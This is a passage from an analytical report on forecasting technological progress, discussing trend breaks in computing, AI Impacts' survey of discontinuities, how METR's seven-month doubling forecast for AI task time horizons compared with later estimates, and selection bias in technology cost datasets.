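In computing, the faster progress after the break lasted much longer. The economist William Nordhaus compared the performance of computing devices over two centuries and found "a major break in the trend around World War II" (quoted by Nagy and colleagues). Performance had improved slowly with mechanical calculators, then improved rapidly for more than half a century with electronic computers.

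Annual data would have made a change of this size obvious almost immediately. If calculators had been improving by 5% a year, with the usual proportion of noise, a single year of 40% progress would have been five standard deviations above the trend. But nobody kept such a series in the 1940s. Nordhaus published his in 2007, and researchers still can't say how abrupt the change was, because the hyperbola fits the long record about as well as a trend with a break.

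### How common jumps are

Famous cases cannot show how often breaks occur. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, searched more widely for discontinuities, which this report calls level shifts. It measured each one by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had found ten events that clearly exceeded 100 years of progress on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, which multiplied the energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it.

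The survey shows that very large jumps happen, but it is less useful for setting a prior probability. AI Impacts looked mainly where it or its readers suspected a jump, so jumps look more common in the survey than they would in technologies picked at random. It also looked at many measures, including narrow ones, on which large jumps are easier to make. And even a jump of 100 years does not show whether the slope changed afterwards. The six information-technology series suggest roughly one change of pace per century each, or a 1% chance a year, but they overlap heavily and come from a field known for accelerating.

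### METR's seven-month doubling

One forecast of AI progress is now old enough to check. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and the long-run doubling time at about seven months. The table extends that trend from Sonnet's release and compares it with METR's later estimates. The estimates for the first three models come from the original task suite.

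| Model | Forecast (hours) | METR's estimate (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.8–2.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.1–4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 1.8–21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 | 12 | 5.3–66 |

The seven-month trend's forecasts were too low every time, but they stayed within METR's intervals until 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the trend gave 3.1 hours, while the lower bound of METR's interval was 8.5 hours. Even by December 2026, the trend would have reached only about seven hours.

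The change of tasks explains little of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite, which raises every forecast by a fifth. To get from there to the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, the horizon would have to double every 132 days. Starting from the top of Sonnet's interval, 106 minutes, it would have to double every 179 days, which is still faster than every seven months.

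Kwa and colleagues had also reported a faster doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024, but had little confidence in a trend based on so few models. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt estimated the 2024 doubling time at 185 days. The 143-day trend would have given 4.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6 hours for Mythos Preview, which are also too low but much closer. Here a short recent window was more accurate than the full history, whereas Farmer and Lafond's forecasts kept improving as they used more past data, up to 16 years, the longest window they reported. A longer window is better if the slope is constant and worse if it has changed, but the forecaster doesn't know whether it has changed.

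The history of DNA sequencing is a reason not to extrapolate from very short windows. *AGI Progress Journal*, a newsletter, reported METR's estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons, as of 20 February 2026, as 183 days for the whole period and 123 days since 2023. The newsletter's own estimate for the latest six months was 45.5 days, a pace that would multiply horizons by about 260 in a year.

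METR's forecast failed partly because its error band was too narrow. METR predicted that AI would reach a horizon of one working month around mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Kwa and colleagues noted that this interval excluded future changes in the trend, which were among their largest sources of uncertainty. A random walk model includes some of that uncertainty. If AI horizons were as noisy, relative to their speed of improvement, as the 53 technologies were, a one-year forecast based on six years of data would have a standard error of about a factor of 2.6. Opus 4.6's horizon, 4.7 times the forecast, would then be only 1.6 standard errors above it. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates the relation between speed and noise beyond the fastest technology in the sample. But it suggests the miss is weaker evidence of a trend break than METR's intervals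 alone imply.

The benchmark trend may also be a poor guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that time horizons at 80% success estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap is expected because everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, and a constant gap would not change the growth rate. More relevantly, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the acceleration on benchmarks will have been only partly an acceleration in useful work. However, four months is a short period, and the extrapolated horizons are not direct measurements.

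### The technologies that kept improving

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* cites Nagy and colleagues' comparison of 62 technologies as evidence that exponential trends are surprisingly common. But the comparison included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data, which excludes most products that failed early.

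Farmer and Lafond's backtest used information from the future, because they decided which technologies to drop by looking at each complete series. A forecaster partway through would not have known which technologies would go on improving. The 13 they dropped include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, and crude oil, whose cost showed no clear trend. They found that leaving out further data did not change their basic results, but that doesn't show what would happen if the 13 were included.

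Chemicals account for 39 of the 53 technologies, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, just before the oil crisis. A longer record would probably contain more breaks.

*Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* partly avoids this bias by also backtesting its method on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones, which have largely finished spreading around the world. These series include the slowdown that young technologies have not yet reached. But they measure how much of a technology people installed, not how good it was.

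Lasting slowdowns look rare in databases of steadily improving technologies, and accelerations look common in lists of famous ones. AI would be unusual in either group. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, DNA sequencing improved fastest, at 0.84 a year in natural logarithms. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows by 1.93 a year on the same scale, so their error formula has never been tested on anything half as fast.
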